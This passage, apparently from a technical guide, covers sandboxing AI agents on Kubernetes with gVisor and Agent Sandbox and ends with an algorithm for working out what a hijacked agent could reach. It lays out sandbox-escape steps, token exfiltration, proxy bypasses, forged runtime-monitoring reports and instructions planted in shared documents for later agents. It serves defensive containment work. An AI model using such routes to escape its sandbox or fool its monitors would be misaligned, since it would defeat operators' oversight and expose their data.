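Packet filters that run inside the pod are less dependable. Some service meshes, for example, use an init container to install `iptables` rules that redirect the pod's traffic to a local proxy. In a gVisor pod, those rules go to Netstack instead of the host kernel. According to gVisor's *Applications*, Netstack supports `iptables` only partially, and the project aims to support what Docker needs to run inside a sandbox, but not necessarily more.

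gVisor's support for `nftables`, the newer Linux packet filter, is off by default. An operator can turn it on, but gVisor's *package nftables* describes support for only a subset of the filter's functions. A mesh that uses an unsupported rule might fail to start, which is inconvenient but safe. If the pod instead started without the rule, the agent's traffic could bypass the local proxy, which would be more dangerous.

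`iptables` rules that a program on the node installs in the pod's network namespace need separate testing because they may not apply to the sandbox's traffic. Linux normally applies these rules as its own network stack processes a packet, but gVisor's Netstack does that processing itself and writes a finished packet to the interface. This is a good reason to use NetworkPolicy, enforced by a plugin on the node's side, as the main restriction and to treat filters in the pod as an extra.

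An attacker who takes over the Sentry can ignore any rule that Netstack enforces. For example, they could ignore a cap that gVisor sets on the sandbox's outgoing bandwidth, but a limit that the node enforces, like Snowflake's, would still apply.

A compromised Sentry could also forge the source address of its packets, because the raw socket carries complete packets. The tool servers accept connections only from the gateway, but a plugin that identifies senders by address alone might let through a packet forged with the gateway's address. Operators should therefore check that their plugin drops packets whose source address doesn't belong to the pod that sent them.

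gVisor's *Networking* describes an experimental mode in which the Sentry sends its packets to a separate proxy process instead of the virtual interface. That process must then do any filtering of outgoing traffic. Depending on where the proxy runs, the network plugin may no longer recognize the traffic as the pod's. If the pod has a second network interface, traffic on that interface bypasses the proxy.

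### What an attacker has to defeat

An attacker who can run a script in the container still has several steps to take before reaching the node through its kernel:

1. They need a flaw in the Sentry that the script can trigger, and a way to use it to run their own code in the Sentry's process.
2. They then face the Sentry's seccomp filter, its empty mount namespace and its limited capabilities. To get past these, they need another flaw, typically in the part of the host kernel that the Sentry can still use.
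3. If that second attack succeeds, they control the node and can reach its other pods.

gVisor argues that an escape requires exploiting both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. This is the main security argument for gVisor, and it is a good one for attacks through ordinary system calls. The same flaw is unlikely to exist in two independently written kernels, so an attacker who knows a flaw in Linux can't simply use it from inside the sandbox.

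The argument is weaker for flaws that don't depend on an ordinary system call, because one such flaw could be enough to escape the sandbox. A processor or kernel occasionally mishandles an event that any running program can cause, and gVisor relies on the host to defend against attacks that exploit this. An attacker might also be able to reach a flaw in the host's call-interception code without first taking over the Sentry.

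An attacker may not need to reach the node. Compromising the Sentry gives them control of every container in the pod, because the containers share it. They can then read any file mounted in the pod and send packets to any address the network rules permit.

A proxy that adds credentials to the agent's requests is safer in a separate pod than in the agent's own. If they share a pod, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the Sentry could get the credentials. With separate pods, the attacker would still have to break into the proxy or escape to the node it runs on. Running each untrusted job in its own sandbox also keeps a job that exploits such a flaw from reaching another job's data.

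An attacker who escapes the container first reaches gVisor's kernel, not the host, but might then escape that kernel and reach the host. *gVisor Isolation*, documentation for Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project that runs agents, says the attacker reaches only gVisor's kernel, which leaves out the possibility of this second escape.

### Flaws in gVisor itself

The Sentry reimplements a large part of Linux, so it will contain mistakes. It is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in kernels written in C, but Go can't prevent a wrong permission check. gVisor's developers have to bypass Go's protections in a few places. They confine that code to files whose names end in `unsafe.go`, which makes it easier to review.

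The gVisor project has a process for reporting security flaws and investigates crashes in production. It also continuously fuzzes the Sentry, which means feeding it large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. Zujkowski reports in *Sandboxing Untrusted Containers with gVisor* that a research tool called G-Fuzz found vulnerabilities in gVisor that the established fuzzer Syzkaller had missed. Because this is a personal blog post, it is weak evidence about how serious those flaws were, but it illustrates that continuous testing doesn't find everything.

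An operator can't estimate the probability of escape from any of this, or from the number of known flaws, which depends on how hard people have looked for them. The Sentry therefore needs security updates as promptly as the host kernel does.

gVisor also keeps growing. gVisor's *Blog* announced in September 2026 that it could run systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux machines, after developers added several major kernel interfaces. Such additions let more software run in a sandbox, but they also give attackers more code to examine.

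gVisor's wide use is somewhat reassuring. Tencent engineers reported in April 2026 that the company runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. They had also compared gVisor with ordinary containers more than 74,000 times to check whether programs ran correctly. Those tests are good evidence of compatibility but provide little evidence of how well the sandbox withstands a skilled attacker.

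### Where the protection ends

gVisor's project description on the Go package site warns against confusing it with a tool that limits what a service may access. gVisor also advises care about which data a container receives. For a script in the code runner, the boundary looks like this:

| What the script tries to do | Does gVisor prevent it? | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit a flaw in a host system call | Usually, because the script can't make the call directly | Updates for the host kernel |
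| List the node's processes or change its clock | Yes, the script can affect only the sandbox's own | Updates for gVisor |
| Use up the node's memory or processor time | No | cgroup limits on the pod |
| Connect to a forbidden address | No | Network policies |
| Use a service account token mounted in the pod | No | No token, or an account with few permissions |
| Change files on a writable shared volume | No | A read-only mount or a separate volume |
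| Attack a service that listens on the node | No | Updates and credential checks for that service |
| Send a harmful call that the gateway permits | No | Narrower rules at the gateway |
| Learn secrets through a hardware side channel | No | Hardware and kernel fixes, or separate nodes |

The Sentry lets a script read a token like any other file in the container. gVisor can't distinguish a script that uses the token for its job from one that includes it in its output. In the example cluster, the code runner can't connect to the API server, but it can return the token through the gateway. Someone with a route to the API server could then use the token.

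gVisor protects some files from changes, which makes it easier to assume wrongly that shared volumes are protected too. By default, it puts an overlay on the container's root file system, so a script can replace a system program without altering the original image on the node. Volumes mounted from outside have no overlay by default, so the script's changes go to the real files.

Suppose the code runner and the documents server share a volume so that scripts can save reports. A hijacked agent could send a script that replaces an internal document with one containing new instructions. Another agent might later read the document and follow them. If a program outside the sandbox runs files from the volume, the script could also save code there for that program to run, without exploiting either kernel.

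An operator can configure an overlay for mounted volumes too, but the overlay hides the scripts' changes from other pods. For input data, a read-only mount is simpler. For output, the code runner should have its own volume, and any program that reads the volume should treat its contents as untrusted.

Resource limits also have to come from outside the sandbox, because gVisor's internal cgroups count memory and processor time but don't enforce limits. The host can cap the whole pod, which protects the node's other workloads. One runaway script can still starve another in the same pod, which is another reason to give each job its own sandbox.

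#### Hardware side channels

A side channel reveals information indirectly, for example through how long an operation takes. Spectre and related processor flaws let one program infer data that belongs to another on the same machine. gVisor intercepts system calls and certain memory events but otherwise lets a script use the processor freely, so a script can attempt a side-channel attack without involving the Sentry.

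Protection against processor flaws has to come from the hardware, its firmware and the host kernel. Many of the host's protections still work for a sandboxed program. Running the program in a virtual machine doesn't automatically protect against these flaws either. gVisor's documentation gives the example of L1TF, a flaw that could expose one virtual machine's data to another on the same processor core.

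Sandboxes that use the same file can also share the host memory that holds it. This saves memory, but the gVisor project notes that side channels remain possible. If the code runner shares a node with the customer database, customer records may be in that node's memory while an attacker's script is running. Placing the code runner on nodes that handle no sensitive data removes most of the reason to attempt a side-channel attack.

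#### What the node can no longer see

The Sentry also hides the script's activity from security tools that run on the node. Those tools normally monitor for signs such as an unexpected program starting or a process opening a password file. With gVisor, they can detect the Sentry's calls to the host kernel, but not directly which programs run inside the sandbox or which system calls those programs make.

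gVisor has a runtime monitoring feature that can report activity inside the sandbox. It should detect a hijacked program that behaves strangely, but an attacker who took over the Sentry could presumably falsify the reports. The network plugin's logs don't have that weakness, because the plugin records the pod's traffic from the node's side. They don't cover loopback traffic between containers in the pod, so an operator who wants a trustworthy record of those connections has to put the containers in separate pods.

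## Running agents under gVisor on Kubernetes

On most clusters, a pod runs under gVisor only if its specification includes the one line that selects it. Without that line, the pod starts as an ordinary container without warning.

### Assigning a pod to gVisor

A RuntimeClass is a Kubernetes object that gives a name to one way of running containers. This one refers to `runsc`, gVisor's runtime program:

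```yaml
apiVersion: node.k8s.io/v1
kind: RuntimeClass
metadata:
  name: gvisor
handler: runsc
```

A pod uses it as follows:

1. The pod's specification contains `runtimeClassName: gvisor`.
2. The scheduler picks a node. If only some nodes have gVisor, a node selector has to steer the pod to one of them.
3. The kubelet on that node looks up the RuntimeClass and passes the name `runsc` to the container runtime.
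4. The container runtime starts the pod with `runsc` instead of `runc`, which starts ordinary containers.

If the node doesn't have `runsc`, the pod fails to start, which is inconvenient but safe. Forgetting `runtimeClassName` is more dangerous because the pod appears to work but runs without gVisor.

An admission policy can catch that mistake. Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE* describes one that rejects a sandbox unless it names the `gvisor` class, selects a gVisor node and tolerates those nodes' taint (a mark that keeps other pods away). The policy can check only the class's name, so a RuntimeClass called `gvisor` that pointed to `runc` would pass. Running `uname -a` inside the pod is a quick test, since it should show gVisor's kernel version instead of the node's.

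### A hardened specification, line by line

This specification for the example cluster's code runner adapts one by Podala Narasimha:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: code-runner
  namespace: tools
  labels: {app: code-runner}
spec:
  runtimeClassName: gvisor
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 1000
  containers:
  - name: runner
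    image: registry.internal/code-runner@sha256:<digest>
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
      capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
    volumeMounts:
    - {name: work, mountPath: /workspace}
    resources:
      limits: {memory: 1Gi, cpu: "1", ephemeral-storage: 512Mi}
  volumes:
  - name: work
    emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 500Mi}
```

Each setting after `runtimeClassName` removes a weakness that gVisor leaves:

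| Setting | What a script could do without it, even under gVisor |
|---|---|
| `automountServiceAccountToken: false` | Read the pod's token and return it through the gateway |
| `runAsNonRoot`, `runAsUser` | Change files that belong to root on any writable volume |
| `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` | Become root by running a program that grants root's rights |
| `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` | Replace the Python interpreter or a library that the next script will use |
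| `capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}` | Ignore file permissions, if it also becomes root |
| `limits` | Use up the node's processor time, memory or disk space |
| `emptyDir` instead of a directory on the node | Read or change the node's own files |

`runAsNonRoot` only makes Kubernetes refuse to start a container as root, so an image that normally runs as root also needs `runAsUser`. Both settings matter more if someone later removes the `runtimeClassName` line, because a script that escapes from an ordinary container while running as root usually has root privileges on the node.

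The token setting stops Kubernetes from adding a token automatically, but a specification can still mount one by hand as a projected volume. Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* describes a policy that blocks those volumes too. The policy also checks init containers, where someone could otherwise hide a privileged program even if the main container is well secured.

That policy applies only to the project's Sandbox objects, so its rules don't cover an ordinary pod in the same namespace. It also doesn't require a read-only root file system. Blocking the metadata service takes a network rule. The policy's documentation suggests that forbidding `hostNetwork` effectively blocks the service, but pods without `hostNetwork` can often reach it too.

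Sharing a directory from the node is risky even when the mount is read-only, because a script may be able to tell from how fast it can read a file whether another container has used that file recently. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), a study of such leaks across containers and virtual machines, points out that gVisor doesn't necessarily make private copies of the host's files.

Podala Narasimha adds a rule for Tetragon, a tool that monitors the node's kernel, to kill any sandboxed process that opens a token file. This probably wouldn't work under gVisor. The rule matches the path that the script uses, but the Sentry resolves that path inside the sandbox, and the file has a different path on the host, so leaving the token out of the sandbox is better protection than the rule.

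### What to put in a sandbox

The code runner needs gVisor most because it runs scripts that an attacker may have written. In Google's tutorial *Deploying Secure AI Agents on GKE*, an agent framework determines when to run code, and the code runs in a gVisor sandbox.

The case for sandboxing the agent process is less clear-cut. The support agent only sends tool calls, so an attacker would need a flaw in the agent program to run code in its pod. A coding agent that runs shell commands in its own pod lets an attacker run code there without such a flaw, so it belongs in a sandbox. kagent, a framework for running agents on Kubernetes, lets operators sandbox an agent by changing its kind from `Agent` to `SandboxAgent`.

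Sandboxing the support agent still seems sensible because the agent spends most of its time waiting for a model, so slower system calls don't slow it down much. But the agent and the code runner should stay in separate pods, because a script running in the agent's pod could also contact the gateway and the model endpoint.

Third-party tool servers are good candidates for gVisor because the operator didn't write their code, which could be malicious. Zvonko Kaiser, who works on the virtual-machine runtime Kata Containers, told the open-infrastructure publication Superuser that the XZ backdoor illustrates this danger. The backdoor was malicious code hidden in a widely trusted compression library. gVisor would make it harder for a malicious tool server to attack the node, but the server could still misuse its own credentials and data.

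The case for sandboxing the company's own ticket, document and database servers is weaker. They parse text from attackers but don't run it, and they may make enough system calls for gVisor to slow them noticeably. I would sandbox them if tests showed an acceptable slowdown, and otherwise keep them on different nodes from the code runner.

### One sandbox per session

gVisor doesn't isolate tasks that share a sandbox. Suppose an agent working on a ticket sends the sandbox a script that saves a customer's records in `/workspace`, and the next ticket comes from an attacker. If the same sandbox serves both tickets, the attacker's script can read those records or leave a background process that copies data from later tickets.

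The operator has to replace the whole pod after each session (the agent's work on one ticket), because an `emptyDir` volume lasts as long as its pod and so survives a container restart. An attacker who hijacks a session can then still steal data from it, but not from sessions that have ended.

Anything that outlasts the pod can bring a compromise back. Agent Sandbox's *Self-Hosted Sandboxes* describes a setup where Anthropic runs the agent's loop and the customer's cluster runs its tool calls, with one session per pod. The documentation concludes that a compromised sandbox endangers only one session, but the design it describes casts doubt on this.

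The pod's key belongs to the whole environment, so a script that stole it could presumably interfere with other sessions. The pod also mounts the output storage before its session is determined, then creates a link to that session's subdirectory. The link doesn't restrict access, so unless the storage has its own permissions for each session, a script could read other sessions' files through the mounted directory.

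Separate storage for each session would fix the file problem but make sessions slower to start. For the key, Anthropic's security guidance for its coding agent suggests keeping credentials outside the boundary that contains the agent. A credential proxy like Cloudflare's would do this.

### The Agent Sandbox project

Replacing a pod for every ticket is tedious to arrange by hand. Agent Sandbox, a project of the Kubernetes group for running applications, automates it with four objects:

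| Object | What it does |
|---|---|
| `Sandbox` | Runs one pod with a stable name and, if needed, storage that outlasts the pod |
| `SandboxTemplate` | Holds a pod specification and network rules for reuse |
| `SandboxWarmPool` | Keeps a number of unused sandboxes running |
| `SandboxClaim` | Takes one sandbox from a pool |

In the example cluster, this would split the code runner in two. A small dispatcher would receive calls from the gateway, and the sandboxes would run the scripts. The dispatcher would need these objects:

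```yaml
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxTemplate
metadata: {name: code-runner, namespace: tools}
spec:
  networkPolicy:
    ingress:
    - from:
      - podSelector:
          matchLabels: {app: dispatcher}
    egress: []
  podTemplate:
    spec: ...          # the pod's spec from above
---
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxWarmPool
metadata: {name: code-runner, namespace: tools}
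spec:
  replicas: 5
  sandboxTemplateRef: {name: code-runner}
  updateStrategy: {type: Recreate}
---
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxClaim
metadata: {name: ticket-4711, namespace: tools}
spec:
  warmPoolRef: {name: code-runner}
```

For each ticket, the dispatcher creates a claim and reads the sandbox's address from the claim's status. It sends scripts to that address and deletes the claim when the ticket is finished. Meanwhile, the pool starts a replacement sandbox. The dispatcher needs a route to the API server and permission to manage claims, but it never runs the agent's scripts.

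Agent Sandbox leaves isolation to whichever runtime the pod requests, so a `Sandbox` doesn't necessarily run under gVisor. The first example in the project's *Overview* doesn't request a runtime, so on most clusters it would start an ordinary container.

According to Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API*, a sandbox never expires unless someone sets a shutdown time. When an operator changes a template, for example to install a security fix, the pool leaves its waiting sandboxes unchanged unless its update strategy is `Recreate`. The service account token is off by default only for sandboxes made from a template.

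#### Network defaults

If a template contains no network rules, the open-source project creates a NetworkPolicy for its sandboxes. This policy allows incoming connections only from the project's router, which passes requests to sandboxes. It blocks outgoing connections to internal addresses and the metadata service but allows connections to the public internet.

The project's default policy would give scripts in the example cluster internet access even though the `tools` namespace denies egress by default, because NetworkPolicy permissions are additive. The empty `egress` list in the template above prevents this. A `Sandbox` created directly, without a template, gets no network policy from the project.

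Google Cloud describes its managed version as having a "Default Deny" posture, but says only that sandboxed code can't reach unauthorized internal networks or the cluster's control plane, not whether it can reach the internet. Since the managed version uses the open-source controller, sandboxed code can probably reach the internet there too, so an operator should set the egress rules explicitly.

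#### Versions

In November 2026 the open-source release of Agent Sandbox was v1.0.2, with its API at `v1beta1`. According to the project's comparison of the open-source version and Google's add-on, the add-on still serves `v1alpha1`, and operators who switch should change the version in their files. Changing the version may not be enough, because claims in Google Cloud's examples refer to a template, while `v1beta1` claims must refer to a warm pool.

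Google supplies the gVisor nodes and the admission policy with its add-on, whereas an operator who installs the open-source version has to provide both.

#### Start-up time

The project's main reason for warm pools is speed. Kubernetes puts the overhead of starting a new pod at about a second, which is noticeable when an agent resumes to answer someone. Google claims less than a second for a sandbox from a warm pool. *Introducing Agent Sandbox* (Royal, 2025) calls this up to 90% better than a cold start, and Red Hat (2026) describes allocation "in milliseconds". All of these figures come from organisations promoting the software, and none comes with a description of the test.

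Agent Sandbox's *Performance Assessment* sets pass thresholds of one second for the median claim and five seconds for the 99th percentile in its main load test. These thresholds are not measured results, and the test uses ordinary containers unless someone selects gVisor. According to the same guide, one pool can sustain a refill rate of about 70 to 85 sandboxes a second. A company that starts sandboxes faster than that will eventually empty the pool, so it has to divide them among several pools.

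### What gVisor costs

gVisor's overhead depends on how often a program uses the kernel. A script that does arithmetic on data already in memory runs directly on the processor, so gVisor should add very little overhead.

Allocating memory is slower in gVisor than in an ordinary container because gVisor has to map memory twice, from the program to the Sentry and from the Sentry to the host. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) compared programs running directly on the host, in ordinary containers, in gVisor and in Firecracker, Amazon's software for small virtual machines. In its test, one program allocated memory for 80 minutes while up to seven others joined it, one every ten minutes. gVisor was slower than an ordinary container even before the others started.

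gVisor also slowed down as the others joined, since they competed for the same lock in the host kernel. Ordinary containers slowed down too, but Firecracker didn't, because a virtual machine can reuse memory that the host has already given it. A node packed with data-analysis sandboxes could therefore perform worse than a test of one sandbox suggests.

A code runner probably performs worst under gVisor when it does many small file operations. Installing packages or searching a large repository can involve thousands of opens and reads, and the Sentry handles each one. With directfs off, which is the safer setting, many of them also need a round trip to the Gofer. An operator should time a typical package installation with both settings before choosing.

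Network traffic has more overhead because the Sentry builds and processes the packets itself. Snowflake's results suggest that large transfers can still be fast on a well-tuned system, but they are of little use for predicting the performance of a tool server that answers many small requests. The example code runner hardly uses the network, so the overhead should barely affect it.

Benchmarks from before mid-2023 are outdated because they predate gVisor's switch to Systrap and directfs. Their figures for system calls and file operations may make gVisor look slower than it is now.

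### Ordinary containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

Kata Containers gives each pod its own virtual machine with a Linux kernel inside. Operators select it through RuntimeClass, as they do gVisor, and Agent Sandbox supports both.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Kata or another small virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a script can attack first | The host kernel | The Sentry | The guest's Linux kernel |
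| What still separates it from the node | Nothing, if the kernel attack succeeds | Limits on the Sentry's process, and the host kernel | The virtual machine software and the host kernel |
| Compatibility | Nearly all Linux software | Some programs fail because a system call is missing | Nearly all Linux software |
| Hardware | No special requirements | No special requirements with Systrap | Virtualization support, which some cloud machines don't offer |
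| Start-up | Fastest | Also has to start the Sentry | Also has to boot a kernel |

Warm pools hide much of the difference in start-up time. They don't reduce the memory each virtual machine needs, and idle virtual machines in the pool still use that memory.

Kata normally relies on the host kernel for virtualization and on a program that imitates devices for the guest. gVisor's reliance on the host's operating system is therefore an incomplete reason to rank its isolation below Kata's, as *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) does. To escape from either runtime, an attacker must find a flaw in a layer designed to stop them, and it isn't obvious which layer has fewer flaws.

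There is also little evidence that directly compares the speed of gVisor and Kata. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), a paper about protected containers on Arm processors, tested the nginx web server with files of various sizes. Ordinary containers served about 820 requests a second for the smallest files, while Kata was the slowest option at almost every size. The test didn't include gVisor, so it suggests only that Kata slows web traffic as well.

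The choice between gVisor and Kata often depends on the cloud provider. Podala Narasimha reports that GKE offers managed gVisor and AKS offers managed Kata, while operators on EKS have to install and patch either one themselves. *Open Collaboration for Secure AI Workloads* (Kaiser, 2025) says Kata's integration with Agent Sandbox works but has little documentation. An operator who uses Kata must also edit the project's admission policy, which accepts only `gvisor`.

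For the example code runner, gVisor seems the better default because Python scripts rarely need unusual system calls and the nodes need no special hardware. Kata makes more sense for agents that build kernels, run their own containers or otherwise need a complete Linux environment.

### When the host is not trusted

gVisor and Kata both depend on the host to enforce their limits. If an attacker already controls the host, they can read a sandbox's memory, change its network rules or delete its logs. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, proposed a design in November 2026 for that situation.

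Airlock runs the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from the host. The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk, so every file and network request goes to the supervisor's machine, which checks it against the policy, adds any credentials and logs it. An attacker who takes over both the agent's kernel and the host still can't change the policy or read the credentials, as long as the processor, its firmware and the supervisor remain sound.

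In the prototype, the protection reduced network throughput by 51% to 70% compared with running the agent and supervisor in one virtual machine. File performance fell by less than 15% overall, though small writes took longer. Abdollahi and colleagues took these measurements on a development board that only approximates the intended Arm hardware.

Airlock can't prevent a hostile host from stopping the agent, and it can't detect whether a permitted request is harmful. It also requires changes to the processor's firmware, so an operator can't install it on an ordinary cluster. Versions for AMD and Intel processors would require those companies' help.

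## Calculating what a compromised agent could reach

With all the network rules in place, the support agent's pod can connect to three of the 14 items around it. These are its direct reach. Its effective reach is larger because it also includes whatever the agent can act on through the services it contacts. For example, the gateway forwards the agent's calls to tool servers, which query their stores for it. An operator can calculate both direct and effective reach from the cluster's configuration.

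The calculation ignores what the model is likely to do. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) prove in *SoK* that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. They consider an agent that simulates another program and deletes everything if that program finishes. Deciding whether such an agent is safe means deciding whether the simulated program will finish, which is the halting problem and has no general solution.

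The proof by Shi and colleagues is a good reason to use an agent's permissions, which are finite and written down, instead of its expected behavior to calculate what it could reach if compromised. Their conclusion that fixed permissions fail for agents goes further than the proof, since a gateway can refuse a deletion without having predicted it.

### When one item can use another

The agent and the 14 items can be treated as points in a graph. (Mathematicians call these points nodes, but "node" here still means a machine.) An edge from A to B means that A can use B, so the network has to permit the connection and B has to accept A's requests. B might accept them because A holds a credential, because B recognizes A's identity, or because B accepts requests from anyone.

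In a cluster without network policies, for example, the agent can connect to the customer database but doesn't have the password, so the graph has no edge between them. The database server has both the route and the password.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists what determines an agent's blast radius, including its credentials, file permissions, network routes, and any services that will act for it. Those services are the easiest to miss. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a system whose sandbox has no route to the outside. If the guard that checks tool calls approves an outside request, the program running the agent makes the request itself. The designers chose this because the sandbox alone would have blocked legitimate traffic. Someone who read only the sandbox's network rules would wrongly conclude that the agent couldn't reach anything outside.

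In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) applies the term to agents, which act with their users' privileges when they call tools. A tool server can also be a confused deputy if it does something for a hijacked agent that the agent couldn't do itself.

An attacker who can only call a service can do less than one who controls it. A caller of the tickets server can use the tools it offers, within the gateway's rules. An attacker who controls the server can run code in its pod, use its password and all its connections, and bypass its checks. There is almost no difference for the code runner, because it is designed to run the caller's code. The difference is large for the gateway, where a caller can use only the permitted tools but an attacker in control can contact all four tool servers.

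Giving each tool separate credentials limits what an attacker can reach through a compromised agent. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes an agent that investigates intrusions and runs each tool under its own role, with only the permissions that tool needs.

### The algorithm

The algorithm starts from the agent and keeps adding whatever the attacker can use, along with any credentials and connections this provides:

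```
controlled = {agent}
usable     = {}
keys       = credentials that code in the agent's pod can read

repeat
  for each item X:
    add X to usable if
      a controlled item can connect to X, and X accepts that
      item's identity, one of the keys, or anyone
      or
      a usable item will act on X for its callers
    if X is usable and runs code that callers send it,
      add X to controlled
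    if X is usable,
      add to keys any credential it returns to callers
    if X is controlled,
      add to keys any credential stored there
until a full round adds nothing

effective reach = usable
```

The algorithm never removes anything, and the number of items and credentials it can add is finite, so it eventually stops. For the same reason, the order in which it examines the items doesn't affect the result. Adding a permission can enlarge the result but never shrink it.

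To model a failed control, the operator adds whatever the attacker gains from the failure to the initial `controlled` set. For example, if an attacker takes over the gateway, the set starts with the agent and the gateway. If the attacker escapes from a sandbox, the starting set includes the node and every pod on it.

Credentials are the hardest part to get right because they turn up in places where nobody meant to put them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 520 skills (packages that extend what an agent can do) with credential leaks. Of these, 89.6% leaked credentials during normal use, most often through logs or program output that then entered the model's context. Deleting a leaked credential from the source code doesn't revoke it. After 107 repositories removed theirs, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies.

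Starting the algorithm from other pods is also useful because it shows which of them can reach the agent or its sandboxes. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for training agents, reports that an unrelated pod ran commands in its sandboxes. Their outgoing traffic was blocked, but they accepted incoming requests without checking who sent them.

### Four states of the example cluster

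The counts below depend on several assumptions:

- Each store accepts only its own tool server.
- The payments service accepts anyone who can connect.
- The API server and the metadata service answer at least some requests from anyone who can connect.
- Stolen node credentials don't open anything further.
- The tool servers and stores run on different nodes from the agent, and an attacker can't forge the gateway's network address.

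Take the cluster with only the agent's egress policy, and a gateway that forwards every call. One round at a time, the algorithm finds:

| Round | Newly usable items | How the attacker gets them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resolver, gateway, model endpoint | The agent connects to them |
| 2 | Tickets, documents and database servers, code runner | The gateway forwards calls to them |
| 3 | Tickets store, documents store, customer database | Each server queries its own store for callers |
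| 3 | API server, metadata service, payments service, internet | A script in the code runner connects to them |
| 4 | None | |

The agent has a direct reach of 3 but an effective reach of 14, because the code runner has open egress. Adding the policies for the tool servers and stores, and then narrowing the gateway's rules, gives these totals:

| State of the cluster | Direct reach | Items in effective reach | Effective reach |
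|---|---|---|---|
| No policies | 14 | All the items | 14 |
| Only the agent's egress policy; gateway forwards every call | 3 | All the items | 14 |
| Tool servers and stores restricted too | 3 | Resolver, gateway, model endpoint, the four tool servers, the three stores | 10 |
| Gateway also permits only the ticket and document tools | 3 | Resolver, gateway, model endpoint, tickets server, documents server, tickets store, documents store | 7 |

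Direct reach stays at 3 in the last three states, but the attacker can use twice as many items in the worst state as in the best. An operator who checks only which connections the agent's pod can open would see no difference among the three states.

The narrow gateway rules also stop the agent from looking up customer records or running scripts. If its job requires the database tool, the lowest possible total is 9, because the database server and the customer database become reachable again. The operator then has to limit which records the tool returns.

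### Removing one control at a time

The total of 7 depends on every control working. Removing each control in turn shows how much depends on it:

| What fails | Items added to the 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Egress rules on the tool servers | None | 7 |
| Ingress rule on the tool servers | None | 7 |
| An attacker takes over the gateway | Database server, code runner, customer database | 10 |
| Someone opens the agent's egress | API server, metadata service, payments service, internet | 11 |
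| The agent's sandbox fails, with the gateway on another node | API server, metadata service, payments service, internet | 11 |
| The agent's sandbox fails, with the gateway on the same node | All seven remaining items | 14 |

An attacker who escapes to the node can connect to the payments service and the internet because the agent's egress rules no longer apply. The tool servers on other nodes still refuse connections that don't come from the gateway, so the attacker can't reach the database server or the code runner. If the gateway runs on the same node, the attacker controls it too and can use it to reach both.

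Keeping the agent on a different node from the gateway and the tool servers is therefore an easy improvement, and a Kubernetes scheduling rule can do it. If the database server shared the agent's node and the gateway didn't, an escape would bring the total to 13, leaving out only the code runner.

Opening the agent's egress by mistake adds the same four items to what a compromised agent could reach as a sandbox failure on a separate node, but it requires a careless edit rather than an exploit. This is a reason to protect the policy at least as carefully as the sandbox, although an attacker who controls a node can do other damage that the total doesn't include.

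In this table, removing only the tool servers' egress rules doesn't change the total, because the gateway already keeps the agent away from the code runner. But if those rules are missing when an attacker takes over the gateway, the attacker can send the code runner a script that connects anywhere, and the total is 14 instead of 10. An operator should also run the algorithm for pairs of failures before deciding that a control isn't needed.

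These counts also depend on the assumptions. If the payments service required a credential that only its real clients have, a sandbox failure would expose 10 items instead of 11 when the gateway runs elsewhere. The assumption about node credentials is riskier because it lowers the total. For example, if the node's cloud credentials allowed an attacker to copy disks, they could read the customer database without connecting to it. An operator who doesn't know what those credentials permit should assume that a sandbox failure exposes all 14 items.

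### Why a count is not enough

Counting what a compromised agent could reach gives the DNS resolver the same weight as the customer database. By that count, opening the agent's egress (11) is worse than losing the gateway (10), even though only losing the gateway exposes the customer database.

Muruaga gives each resource a harm score between 0 and 1. The score is 0.4 times the share of people or systems affected, plus 0.4 times how hard the damage is to undo, plus 0.2 times how sensitive the data is. These are the paper's illustrative values:

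| Resource | Affected | Hard to undo | Sensitive | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Customer record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Sending external email | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

The two decimal places make the scores look more exact than they are. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the customer record would score 0.79 and external email 0.71, which reverses their order. Scoring is useful because it makes a company write down which losses it fears most, but a small difference between two scores means little.

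Adding up scores also misses harm that comes from a combination of factors. Podala Narasimha adopts a test that the software developer Simon Willison popularized and Meta turned into its "Agents Rule of Two". The test checks whether one session combines untrusted input, access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and a way to communicate outside or change something, because serious harm usually requires all three.

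The example cluster in its best state, with a total of 7, still has all three. Customers write the tickets, the documents store holds internal documents, and the agent's replies go back to customers. Halving the number of items didn't remove any of the three, so the gateway still needs to check combined calls.

#### Reading and writing

An attacker who can read internal documents can leak them, and one who can change them can also plant instructions for the next agent that reads them. The simplest way to include this difference is to split each item by operation, so that reading the documents store and writing to it are separate points in the graph. The algorithm works as before. If the documents server's account is read-only, the attacker reaches only the read point.

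*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a practical case for separating read and write permissions. It cites a report on a year of internal agent deployments in which narrow permissions left agents without the information they needed, while broad ones turned small mistakes into large ones. An agent can often have broad read access while a different identity, with narrower permissions, makes the change after someone approves it. However, broad read access is a risk if the agent reads text from strangers.

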